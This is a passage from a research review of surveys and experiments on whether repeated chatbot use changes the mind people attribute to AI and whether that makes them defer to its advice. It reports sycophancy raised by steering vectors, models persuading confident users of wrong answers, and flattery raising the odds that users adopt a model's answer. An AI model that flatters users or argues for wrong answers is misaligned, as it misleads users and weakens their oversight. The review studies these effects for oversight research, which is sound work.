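Frequent users might give higher ratings of a chatbot's mind because they like the product or have learned to talk about it in mental terms, while their beliefs stay the same. A single slider rating does not distinguish these cases from a change in belief, which makes any correlation with use harder to interpret. Researchers could look for consequences of belief, such as whether people feel guilty after insulting the chatbot or change plans to avoid harming it.

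### Which comes first

Even a reliable correlation could arise without use changing anyone's opinion. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot. Half of them rate its consciousness at 30 and half at 10, and nobody changes their mind. The people who gave the higher rating enjoy the chatbot more, so after six months 40 of them still use it daily, compared with only 20 of the others. In a survey at that point, the average rating would be 23 among daily users and 15 among everyone else, so use would appear to have raised ratings by eight points.

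Something similar may well explain the strong relation with companion apps. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of Replika and ChatGPT. Replika users saw their chatbot as more of a person (by 0.62 standard deviations) and felt more emotional trust in it (by 1.20). Replika's design encourages both reactions, but the app also attracts people who want a companion.

Personality may also matter. In a survey of 1,055 people for the Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, a tendency towards delusional thinking correlated at 0.52 with seeing AI as able to sense or perceive its user. The questionnaire for this tendency covers ideas that many people have long before they use a chatbot, such as finding special personal meanings in everyday events. However, the survey measured everything at one time, so it cannot rule out that heavy chatbot use encourages such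 thinking.

Following the same people over time would help if researchers also kept in touch with those who stop using the tool. That is difficult even inside companies. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants*, surveyed 29 developers and got only 11 responses when they asked again about a year later. Agreeable people reported worse experiences with the assistants at work in the first round but better ones in the second. With numbers this small, the reversal could be due to a change of mind, a change in who answered, or chance.

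### Teacher, junior colleague or tool

Surveys of programmers rarely ask whether an AI system is conscious, but some ask what role it plays. *From Teacher to Colleague* (Zakharov, Koshchenko and Sergeyuk, 2025) analyses a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software. In May and June 2024, 3,380 developers chose one or more roles for AI tools from a list that included tool, assistant, teacher, and junior or senior colleague.

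Developers with more years of coding experience were less likely to choose "teacher" (12% lower odds per additional unit of experience) and more likely to choose "junior colleague" (17% higher odds) or "none of the above" (38% higher odds). Experience had no detectable association with choosing "tool" or "assistant".

The survey measured years of coding, not years of working with AI, so it doesn't show that people start out looking up to the AI and end up supervising it as they use it more. Coding experience was almost unrelated to the number of AI tools a person had tried, with a correlation of −0.005. A more likely explanation for the difference is that people compare the tool with themselves. A beginner can learn from an AI that a veteran has to correct, even if both agree about what it can do.

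The role names also combine several judgements. "Junior colleague" suggests a mind, but a senior programmer may mainly use it to mean something useful that makes mistakes and needs review. That would be a fairly accurate view of the coding assistants of early 2024. In another survey, *AI in Software Engineering* (2025), developers most often chose "assistant" and "tool", with about 70 choosing each, and fewer chose colleague or teacher. Coding experience had no significant relation to the other answers in that survey.

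### More use, less trust

Stack Overflow runs the largest repeated survey of developers' trust in AI, and for two years its results seemed to show that developers trusted AI less as they became more familiar with it. The *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output in their development work. 33% trusted it, down from 43% in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. The share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*.

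| Share of Stack Overflow respondents | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | question changed |
| Favourable towards using them | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Unfavourable | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% | question changed |
| Distrust it | 31% | 46% | question changed |

The shift may have occurred because more people used AI tools and found out how often they fail. In the 2025 survey, 66% complained of solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". Changes in the survey may also explain much of the shift. Stack Overflow mentions a new neutral answer in 2025 when discussing a fall in trust among students, but that option should have reduced distrust as well as trust, and distrust rose.

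A change in who answered could explain more of the fall in trust. In 2025, nearly everyone who took the AI section answered the trust question, including the fifth of respondents who did not use AI tools. If only users answered it in 2024, and every non-user in 2025 distrusted AI, then 42% of users trusted the output in 2025 and 31% distrusted it, almost exactly the 2024 figures. Not every non-user can have distrusted AI, so trust among users may have fallen somewhat, but the totals are compatible with a fall much smaller than ten points.

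Comparing groups within 2025 avoids the changes between years, though each group still includes some non-users.

| Group in 2025 | Use AI daily | Trust its accuracy | Distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to code | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| 1–5 years of work | 56% | 34% | 43% |
| 5–10 years | 53% | 33% | 46% |
| More than 10 years | 47% | 31% | 47% |

Learners used AI least often and trusted it most. Among working developers, groups that used it more trusted it slightly more. Neither pattern is strong, but together they suggest that the ability to notice mistakes affects trust at least as much as the amount of use does.

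Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users were favourable towards AI, against 62% of all respondents. This comparison measures liking rather than trust. The second figure includes the daily users, so the gap between them and everyone else must be wider than nine points. Stack Overflow presents the better opinion as something that came with greater use, but it could equally be that people use AI tools daily because they already like them, while those who find them irritating use them only when they have to.

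The sample has its own selection problem. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents volunteer, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's site, blog or mailing list. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions. Developers who now take all their questions to an agent may no longer see the survey, though their views would be the most informative here. Responses fell from more than 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026.

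### Trust with conditions

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) replaced the old trust scale with a question about when people trust AI output. The largest group, 48%, trusted it when they could easily verify it. Another 16% trusted it only for low-risk work, 16% for many tasks but not important decisions, and 7% for many tasks including important decisions. Another 12% did not trust it for most work.

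Stack Overflow reports that trust rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, but the two surveys asked different questions. The 87% includes everyone who expressed some degree of trust. A developer who answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without any change of mind. In Lee and See's sense of trust, the 2026 answer describes a way of managing without much of it. In 2026, 23% of respondents chose one of the two answers that described accepting AI output for many tasks and didn't mention verification.

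It is sensible to trust output that is easy to verify, but people who do so may not actually verify it. A developer who checked every change in January and almost none by June could truthfully give the same survey answer in both months, because the output was just as easy to verify.

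## Experiments on how repeated exposure changes the mind people see in AI

People who use AI more may see more of a mind in it, but a survey cannot show that use is the cause. When the University of Waterloo announced the 2023 ChatGPT survey, Colombatto interpreted it as showing that conversation alone can lead people to think a machine has a mind. Testing that claim requires assigning who has the conversations, or at least asking the same people more than once. Researchers have run such experiments over periods from a few minutes to five weeks, all with chatbots rather than agents that do work.

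### A few minutes of exposure

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026), in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, ran four experiments with systems such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Participants rated how much intelligence and feeling they attributed to the chatbots. Some read a few examples of a chatbot's answers, and others talked to one live. According to QOSHE's summary for general readers, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), brief exposure raised ratings of intelligence and, in some cases, of feeling.

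Reading selected examples sometimes raised the ratings more than live conversation did. Many participants asked plain factual questions, so they saw little of the humour and unusual reasoning that selected examples can show. The effect of exposure therefore depends on what people see. A programmer who spends the day asking an agent to rename variables may see less that resembles a mind than someone who reads a set of clever answers.

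Part of the rise may also come from how people use the rating scale. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) reports that people who had read a model's answers also rated their own minds higher. If exposure leads people to rate minds higher in general, higher ratings for chatbots are less striking. But the same participants came to regard thinking and feeling as less uniquely human, which suggests that their opinion of machines did change. Brief experiments cannot show whether any such change lasts.

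### Four weeks of conversation

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues followed people for much longer in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 of them finished. Another 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had one session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

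All participants talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers changed its manner with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations while it wrote. Adding the vector made the model more relationship-seeking, so that it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed an interest in the user. Subtracting the vector made it cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five multipliers for the vector (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with 0 leaving the model's usual behavior unchanged. In simulated conversations, the steered model kept its manner even when the user asked for a different one, whereas models that were only instructed to be warm or cold changed theirs.

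The researchers also randomly assigned people to talk about either their personal lives or British policy debates, and gave half of the chatbots summaries of their earlier conversations.

The main comparison, between the two relationship-seeking versions and the two relationship-avoiding ones, measures the effect of a model's manner. Because people in both groups talked to a chatbot every weekday, it does not measure the effect of use. Only the ratings that Kirk and colleagues repeated during the month can show a change over time.

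| Rating (0–100) | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Change over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.01 | asked only at the end |
| AI assistants are conscious and have feelings | +4.93 | asked only at the end |
| This AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 | no significant change |
| This AI understands me | +10.34 | −1.70 a week |
| This AI is helpful | +0.22 (not significant) | stable |

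*Effects of manner and of time in Kirk and colleagues*

A model's manner had one of its largest effects on whether people saw it as a friend or a tool, although on average they still placed it nearer to a tool. That rating showed no detectable change between the end of week one, when people first gave it, and the end of week four. They therefore formed their view within the first five conversations, and perhaps in the first. This fits poorly with the idea that people see more in a machine the longer they use it. It also gives no support to the late tipping point that Zaman and Hale proposed looking for, although an average could hide a few people whose ratings jumped in opposite directions.

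Perceived understanding fell by about five points on average between the first week and the fourth, and the decline was steeper for the relationship-seeking models. The score combines three statements: that the user felt connected to the AI, that it was aware of what the user was thinking or feeling, and that it really understood the user. Agreeing with the last two comes close to attributing a mind to the AI.

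Participants may have started with too favorable an impression of the models and corrected it as they became familiar with them, as the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism would predict. They may also have grown bored, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because they felt less understood even by the relationship-avoiding models, which they found slightly more engaging with each session.

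### Seeming conscious and being conscious

Kirk and colleagues asked people how conscious AI assistants seem in use and, separately, whether they really are conscious. The second score combines five questions, on whether AI assistants are conscious, have emotions, are aware of their own existence, feel upset when insulted and feel pleased when thanked. A relationship-seeking manner raised the first score by 11 points and the second by 5. The first question correlated at only about 0.3 with the others, so many people must have thought that AI seems conscious without believing that it is. Surveys that measure perceived consciousness with a single slider may be mixing these two judgments.

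Kirk and colleagues did not ask these questions at the start, so the five-point difference does not show that a month of use raised belief in AI consciousness by five points. If everyone began at 20, the people with relationship-seeking models might have risen to 25 while the others stayed at 20, or the first group might have stayed at 20 while the others fell to 15. Only in the first case would talking to a chatbot have made anyone see more consciousness in AI.

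Among people who had only one session, the gap between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was 0.88 points and not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one chatbot to AI systems as a whole. The difference between 4.93 and 0.88 is probably not due to chance, since the reported p-values imply that it is more than twice its standard error.

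The timing of the questions is a bigger problem for that conclusion. People in the four-week trial answered in the same session as their last regular conversation, while people in the single-session study answered a month after theirs. One conversation might move beliefs by several points for a day or two before the effect wears off. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty, so the two samples may have differed from the start. Asking the four-week participants again after a month without the chatbot would show whether their beliefs lasted.

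Two other features made AI seem more conscious at the end of the month. Talking about personal matters instead of policy added 5.42 points, and giving the chatbot a memory of past conversations added 4.53. Memory also made people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend. These results are consistent with Zaman and Hale's expectation that memory would matter. However, a relationship-seeking manner also made chatbots without memory seem to have it. Among people whose chatbot started afresh every day, those with relationship-seeking models rated it 13 points higher for seeming to remember them.

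The steering changed the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as its warmth. In separate tests, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of multipliers, but its relationship-seeking models probably agreed with people more often. Some of the apparent effect of friendliness may be due to agreement.

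### Five days of advice

Perceived competence rose in a shorter trial by researchers at Google DeepMind, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). The analysis covered 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. For about a third of them, the chatbot started each day with no information about the person. For the rest, it had either summaries of the previous days' conversations or a profile drawn from a long questionnaire.

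After every session, participants rated how competent and useful the chatbot was and chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to it. All three ratings rose from session to session, at about the same rate whether or not the chatbot knew anything about the user. Closeness rose by 0.15 of a picture per session, or 0.6 over the five days. Competence rose by about 0.15 of a standard deviation per session, based on how much one person's ratings vary between sessions. These increases are small, and some people's ratings will have fallen.

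| Rating | Change per session, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Closeness | +0.19 |
| Competence | +0.15 |
| Usefulness | +0.12 |
| Appropriateness | 0.00 |

*Average changes over five sessions in Akbulut and colleagues*

The rating for appropriateness stayed flat, which suggests that people did not raise their other ratings just out of habit or to please the researchers. If they had, they would probably have raised this one too. This evidence is not conclusive, because a rating that starts near the top of its scale has little room to rise.

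The repeated conversations may not have caused the increase. Participants did not rate the chatbot before the first session, so the trial did not measure their first impression, and every group had the same number of conversations. The topic also changed daily, with one session about an ideal relationship, for example, and another about boundaries with a particular person. If everyone took the topics in the same order, the chatbot may have seemed more competent later because the later topics suited it. The analysis also leaves out the tenth of participants who started but did not finish, who may have included those who liked the chatbot least.

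Even if the conversations caused the rise, they did not necessarily make users' judgements more accurate. In the condition without memory or a profile, the chatbot learned nothing between sessions, so its general ability should have been the same on the fifth day as on the first. Participants may have underestimated it at first, or learned to ask better questions and received better answers. They may also have grown fonder of it and rated it more highly as a result. Relationship advice seldom proves right or wrong within five days, so they had little chance to discover whether they were overrating the chatbot. Over the same period, they became slightly more inclined to say that they would act on its advice.

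Akbulut and colleagues asked some questions before the first session and again after the last. Participants became more accepting of people seeking care or friendship from AI, and even more so of people telling it intimate things. Ruling out other causes, such as having thought about the questions for a week, would require a comparison group that skipped the conversations.

### The paperclip task

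The trial ended with a test of over-reliance, meaning more reliance on the AI than its suggestions justified. Participants listed up to twenty uses for a paperclip. The researchers promised ten cents for each physically possible use, and another two dollars if every use on the list was possible. Participants could open a window with twenty suggestions from an AI assistant. The researchers considered ten of these impossible, including slicing loaves of bread and extending a wifi signal. The over-reliance score was the number of impossible suggestions a person copied.

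People with personalised chatbots copied about as many suggestions as people without them. The differences were 0.12 suggestions for the chatbot with a memory and 0.17 for the one with a profile, and neither was significant. The task showed no sign that personalisation leads to over-reliance.

The test cannot show whether five days of use leads to over-reliance, because participants took it only once, after completing five sessions. An average score of three impossible suggestions, for example, could be a rise from one before the study, a fall from five, or no change. To find out, researchers would need to either give the same task to people who had not had the conversations or test the same people before and after them. The before and after tests would need to use different objects, because anyone who noticed the bad suggestions in the first might be more careful in the second.

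The score is also flawed because some of the supposedly impossible uses are possible. A magnetised steel paperclip works as a compass needle, and people pick locks with paperclips. A participant who knew this and copied those suggestions would have counted as over-relying on the assistant, even though the suggestions were correct.

### People who want company

Some people may see much more of a mind in a chatbot than others do, however long they use it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated the chatbot or the games on scales for feeling, consciousness, intelligence and general human likeness, which the researchers averaged into a score for how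 humanlike participants found them.

The more people wanted company, support or someone to talk to on the first day, the more humanlike they later found Replika. Among the 78 chatbot users who finished the study, the correlation was 0.40 over the whole period. It did not grow steadily, measuring 0.34 on day 7, 0.45 on day 14 and 0.38 on day 21. People also attributed some human qualities to the word games, but wanting company made no detectable difference there. This pattern fits the social motive in the three-factor theory.

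Loneliness did not predict the ratings of Replika, perhaps because a person can be lonely without wanting to talk to anyone. In *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found that loneliness predicted how much feeling people attributed to AI, depending on how much they had already used language models, but did not predict how much intelligence they attributed to it. Guingrich and Graziano averaged both kinds of attribution, which could hide such a difference.

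The Replika trial does not show whether people came to see more or less of a mind in the chatbot over time. Guingrich and Graziano left the humanlikeness questions out of the first survey because participants had not yet met the chatbot, and they reported no test of whether the ratings changed between days 7 and 21. Comparing participants randomly assigned to Replika with those assigned to word games does not show this either, because the two groups rated different things.

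Earlier trials suggest that the quality of the chatbot affects the direction of change. Guingrich and Graziano describe a study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short conversations with Mitsuku over three weeks. They became less attracted to it as a social partner and told it less about themselves. Mitsuku is older than today's language models and much worse at conversation. In a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, people who talked to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi about their lives grew more attached to them. The effect of repeated exposure seems to depend on the system's quality, because a weak system gives people more reasons to be disappointed each time they use it.

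### What people hear about AI

People who use an AI system for months also see adverts for it, read news about it and hear what colleagues think, which alone could change how much mind they attribute to it. Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, showed 470 people videos that presented language models in one of those three ways. The companion video raised ratings of a broad range of mental capacities.

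If a video can do that, a company could lead people to attribute more mind to its agent by advertising it as a teammate, and researchers would mistake the rise for an effect of use. To detect the mistake, they would need a comparison group that sees the same publicity without using the agent. This problem doesn't affect Kirk and colleagues' comparison of chatbot manners, because publicity should have reached all five groups equally. It is more likely to affect the changes over time in their trial and in Akbulut and colleagues', although public opinion has less time to shift in four weeks or five days than in a year of work.

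Other ways of framing AI have had less effect. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 participants news stories that described AI in either humanlike or computational terms and found no effect on the mental capacities they attributed to language models. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots, but not above that of adults. They rated its capacity for feeling below that of everything else on the list except robots. A metaphor in a news story may be easier to ignore than a video about companionship.

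Experience with AI may also make people less susceptible to descriptions of it as an actor. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* compared sentences that presented an AI as an actor with sentences that presented it as an instrument. People with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the wording made it the actor, while people with more experience tended to hold it less responsible. Holding an AI responsible is not the same as attributing a mind to it, and experienced users may differ from beginners in other respects. Still, the result suggests that publicity is less likely to explain changes among people who have worked with agents for a year than among newcomers.

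### From conversation to work

These trials lasted many days but included only a few hours of conversation. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total between one hour 40 minutes and three hours 20 minutes. The five sessions of relationship advice took less than two hours, and three weeks with Replika at ten minutes a day took a little over three. A programmer can spend longer than that with a coding agent on the first day. If people decide within five short conversations whether a chatbot is more like a friend or a tool, many programmers will have formed an equivalent view of their agent before the end of their first morning. A study that recruits them after a month would then find stable opinions and miss the change.

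The effects of an AI's manner are the most likely to carry over to coding agents, because random assignment gives the best evidence for them and coding agents have a manner too. These effects would probably be small. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their model at a multiplier of 0.28. The 4.93-point difference in belief in AI consciousness comes from groups whose multipliers differed by 1.5 on average. If the relation is linear, as they roughly found, going from 0 to 0.28 would raise that belief by about one point on a 100-point scale. Conversations about failing tests are also less personal than those that made AI seem most conscious.

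The rise in perceived competence is a weaker guide to how programmers will judge coding agents. A chatbot's advice to set firmer boundaries with a sister may never be shown to be wrong, whereas a coding agent's program may crash within a minute. Visible failures should keep a programmer's opinion of the agent lower and make it more specific to each kind of task. Where errors often stay hidden, though, that opinion could rise as readily as it did among the people seeking advice.

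The largest gap in this evidence is how attributed intelligence changes over time. An agent that plans a job, notices its own mistake and remembers the project's conventions displays the capacities measured by questionnaires on attributed intelligence. Jacobs and colleagues measured attributed intelligence after brief exposure. In the longer trials, Kirk and colleagues asked mainly about consciousness and feelings, Akbulut and colleagues about competence, and Guingrich and Graziano averaged intelligence with feeling. If a programmer came to believe over several months that an agent reasons much better than it first appeared to, but never suspected that it feels anything, none of these longer trials would have detected the change. Researchers would need to ask about reasoning, planning and memory separately, before people first use an agent, after their first day and every month after that.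 They would also need a comparison group of similar people who get the agent later.

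## Experiments on whether attributed mind makes people defer

A programmer's belief that an agent reasons well changes oversight only if it affects what the programmer does. The advice-taking experiment by Colombatto and colleagues is a more direct test of that effect than most, because it measured attributed intelligence, attributed feeling and deference in the same 410 people. However, it used quiz answers from a supposed chatbot rather than an agent's actions.

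### Forty questions about population

Each participant answered forty questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population, and could change each answer after seeing what was presented as ChatGPT's choice. The advice actually came from ten people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

Participants' first answers were right 62.70% of the time, and their final answers were right 63.08% of the time. The advice conflicted with their first answers on 38.57% of questions, and they switched on 58.30% of those. Over forty questions, the average participant therefore switched in about nine of fifteen conflicts and gained 0.15 right answers. Every question had only two options, so each switch either corrected a mistake or introduced one, and the nine switches must have included about 4.6 corrections and 4.4 new mistakes.

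Deferring made little difference to participants' scores because the advice was no better than their own guesses. The advice was right 62.48% of the time, which implies that it was right in almost exactly half of the disagreements, so always switching would have produced about the same score as never switching. Switching only when the advice was right would have raised the score to about 82%, but participants showed no clear ability to recognise those cases.

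Their deference may have been reasonable, since the real ChatGPT would probably have known the populations of large countries better than most people, and participants had no reason to suspect that the label was false. But they did not adjust to how accurate the advice was. They switched in 56.90% of disagreements over the first twenty questions and 59.63% over the last twenty, and those who received more accurate advice did not accept more of it.

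### Intelligence, feeling and consciousness

Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for feeling. In a regression that included both ratings, switching was 0.31 percentage points higher for each extra point of attributed intelligence (95% interval 0.15 to 0.46) and 1.04 percentage points lower for each extra point of attributed feeling (0.04 to 2.04).

The figure of 1.04 for feeling applies only to someone who attributes no intelligence to ChatGPT at all, because the regression allows the effect of one rating to depend on the other. For a person with the average intelligence rating, the published interaction of 0.01 implies a smaller fall of about 0.45 points, though rounding means it could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.75. By the same calculation, among people with the average feeling rating, someone who rated ChatGPT's intelligence 25 points higher than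 another person would switch roughly nine to twelve percentage points more often.

Attributed consciousness had a weak negative correlation with switching (−0.10). A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, favoured no correlation over a positive one by about fifty to one. It did not settle whether the true correlation was zero or slightly negative. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that consciousness ratings reflect both perceived intelligence and perceived feeling, and that the two have opposite effects on deference.

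Participants who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more trust in its advice in general, with a correlation of 0.25. The correlation with stated trust in its quiz advice was only 0.11, and the Bayesian analysis was inconclusive. The same participants' choices gave strong evidence against the idea that belief in machine consciousness makes people defer, but a researcher who had only the questionnaire might have concluded that it does.

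The split has at least two possible explanations. The general question covers every kind of advice, and someone who thinks ChatGPT is conscious may trust it about a quarrel with a friend but not about the population of Colombia. Some people also choose high numbers on any slider, which would make ratings of consciousness and trust rise together without affecting whether anyone changed an answer.

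Frequent chatbot users did not clearly defer more. Each step up the eight-level scale of chatbot use was associated with 0.65 percentage points more switching (95% interval −1.13 to 2.43). Between people who never used chatbots and those who used them more than once a day, that interval is consistent with anything from 8 points less switching to 17 points more. Frequent users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa switched more often (by 2.98 points per step), while frequent users of companion apps switched less often (by 2.33 points per step).

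### Making a machine seem more human

People who think ChatGPT is intelligent may differ in other ways from those who don't. For example, someone who knows little geography might be more impressed by it and also switch to its answers more often. Experiments can reduce this problem by changing the machine, or what people hear about it, and seeing whether their trust changes.

Many researchers expect a human-like machine to win too much trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists human-like language first among the characteristics of models that can contribute to overreliance. Some early evidence supported this expectation. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model that either only displayed its answers or also spoke them. People found the speaking version more human-like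 and its information more accurate. Having the model call itself "I" instead of "the system" raised the perceived accuracy of its information in only one context. However, *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) found that people were no more likely overall to trust products described in human-like terms.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 1,530 American adults from four generations, found that speech again raised both human-likeness and perceived accuracy. Participants aged 18 to 26 gave lower ratings for human-likeness, trust and accuracy than older people did, but speech had a similar effect on every generation. Baby boomers were more likely to check answers about medication and illness elsewhere, while the youngest group was more likely to check answers about cooking.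 The human-likeness ratings included competence, so speech may have made the answers seem more accurate because the system sounded more capable, not because it seemed to feel more.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects. The most human-like version had a name, used emojis, varied its response speed and showed empathy, while the least human-like one was neutral and factual. The most human-like version scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale, but no higher for intelligence, competence or consciousness. Participants then decided how much to entrust to the AI in a game with real money, and the amounts were practically the same for both versions.

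Some countries differed from that average. In Brazil, human-like design raised participants' stated trust, while in Japan a version with a human-like appearance but a factual manner lowered it. These comparisons were exploratory. Also, entrusting money to a chatbot after a chat about food is a different decision from accepting its answer to a question.

In one part of *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people talked to versions of Gemini 2.0 prompted to show minimal, moderate or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.31 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.60. Warmth raised perceived human-likeness by 1.31 points, and competence had no detectable effect on it.

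Most of the increase in trust (1.97 points) came between minimal and medium competence. People therefore noticed when a chatbot was designed to perform badly, which is good calibration. Their trust differed much less between a capable assistant and a slightly better one, although users of current agents face that choice more often. Another 57 people encountered chatbots that varied in empathy. Appearing to share the user's feelings made a chatbot seem more human-like but did not affect trust, while appearing to understand those feelings raised trust by about half a point.

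### Changing the belief instead of the machine

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues repeated their video experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time overall and 80% of the time when it was wrong. The questions often had surprising answers, so Theta's mistakes may have matched what people already believed.

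The video that presented language models as companions again led participants to attribute more intelligence and feeling to them, but it did not detectably change reliance. Agreement with Theta was 76.6% after the companion video, 75.1% after one about machines, 74.4% after one about tools and 75.8% without a video. However, participants who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, while attributing emotion to them did not predict agreement.

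The two results are compatible. Each extra point of attributed cognition on the seven-point scale went with about 1.18 times the odds of agreeing, enough to raise agreement from 75% to 78%. The companion video raised attributed cognition by about half a point, so even if the relation were entirely causal, the video would have raised agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points. The observed difference from the average of the other groups was almost exactly that, but the experiment was far too small to distinguish it from zero, so the null result is weak evidence against an effect of attributed intelligence.

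The machine video did make people less likely to follow Theta's answers when those answers contradicted themselves. People who had watched it followed such answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. In the first experiment, the same video had not lowered the mental capacities that people attributed to language models. People may therefore read an AI's answers more critically without seeing less of a mind in it.

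### Whether practice helps people reject wrong advice

None of these experiments shows what happens as people learn how reliable an adviser is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied this over five short conversations. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the model defend the right answer every time for some participants and the wrong answer every time for others. In the fifth, they had it disagree with every participant.

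| Fifth question | Told the right answers? | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | no | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct | yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct | no | 38% | 48% |

*Share of people who adopted the model's answer in Jones and colleagues*

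When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they deferred much less to a model that had misled them. Without that feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference to how much they deferred. In the third and fourth rows, the model argued for a wrong answer to people who were on average 95% confident in the right one, and it persuaded many of them.

A sensible person might also have deferred, so the 67% is less alarming than it looks. The researchers had chosen earlier questions so that each participant was confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two. From the feedback, participants learned that their own confidence was a poor guide and that the model had been right every time. The model then gave its first wrong answer. Deferring to a model with a good record can be reasonable in general, but it still leaves people exposed to the model's next error.

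Without feedback, some participants seem to have noticed a problem but not acted on it. In the second experiment, people whose assistant had been consistently wrong rated it as more often incorrect than people with a helpful assistant did (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed it just as often on the final question. A questionnaire would have overstated how much people's doubts protected them, just as it would have overstated the effect of attributed consciousness on deference in the population quiz.

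Participants tended to defer from the first conversation, and their deference fell mainly when they saw the model get things wrong. This resembles Muir and Moray's finding in the pasteurising plant that faith mattered most at first. It also gives little support to the idea that users start out sceptical and come to trust an agent only after months of good work, although participants had only five conversations of about a minute each.

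Another experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, without telling participants which they had. When the adviser disagreed with the participant in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of participants and the human advisers persuaded 50%. One might expect the human advisers to do better if people defer to advisers they think have feelings, but participants could not reliably tell that the human advisers were human. Participants who thought their human adviser was human were persuaded about as often (47%) as those who thought the adviser was an AI (51%). GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans.

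### Why perceived competence matters more for oversight

These experiments suggest that people defer to an adviser mainly because they think it is good at the task, and less because they think it has feelings. In the longer chatbot trials, users came to see the chatbots as more competent over five days of use, while a chatbot's manner affected how much users believed it had feelings. If agents have similar effects, users who check an agent's work less after long use are more likely to do so because they think it is capable than because they think it is sentient.

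Making a coding agent sound less like a person would then do little to improve oversight. Quickly showing users evidence of its mistakes, such as a failing test, should help more, since Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted their reliance only when they learned the right answers.

Users can also be right when they come to see an agent as more competent, so more deference does not always mean worse oversight. Deference becomes a problem when users judge competence by something other than the quality of the work. In the third experiment, participants either discussed a question with the model or saw only its answer. The model persuaded 42% of those who talked to it and 17% of those who saw only the answer, although on the final question it was wrong every time. A coding agent's fluent explanation of why its change is safe could likewise make a reviewer more confident without making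 the change safer.

An agent's manner may still affect whether people defer to it. Across the experiments, people were more likely to adopt the model's answer when it flattered them. The odds were about 2.5 times as high when its first message contained flattery, even after accounting for what the participant had written first. The researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so the model may partly have been flattering people who were already inclined to agree. Flattery can also work on people who don't believe that the machine has feelings.

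### From quiz answers to an agent's actions

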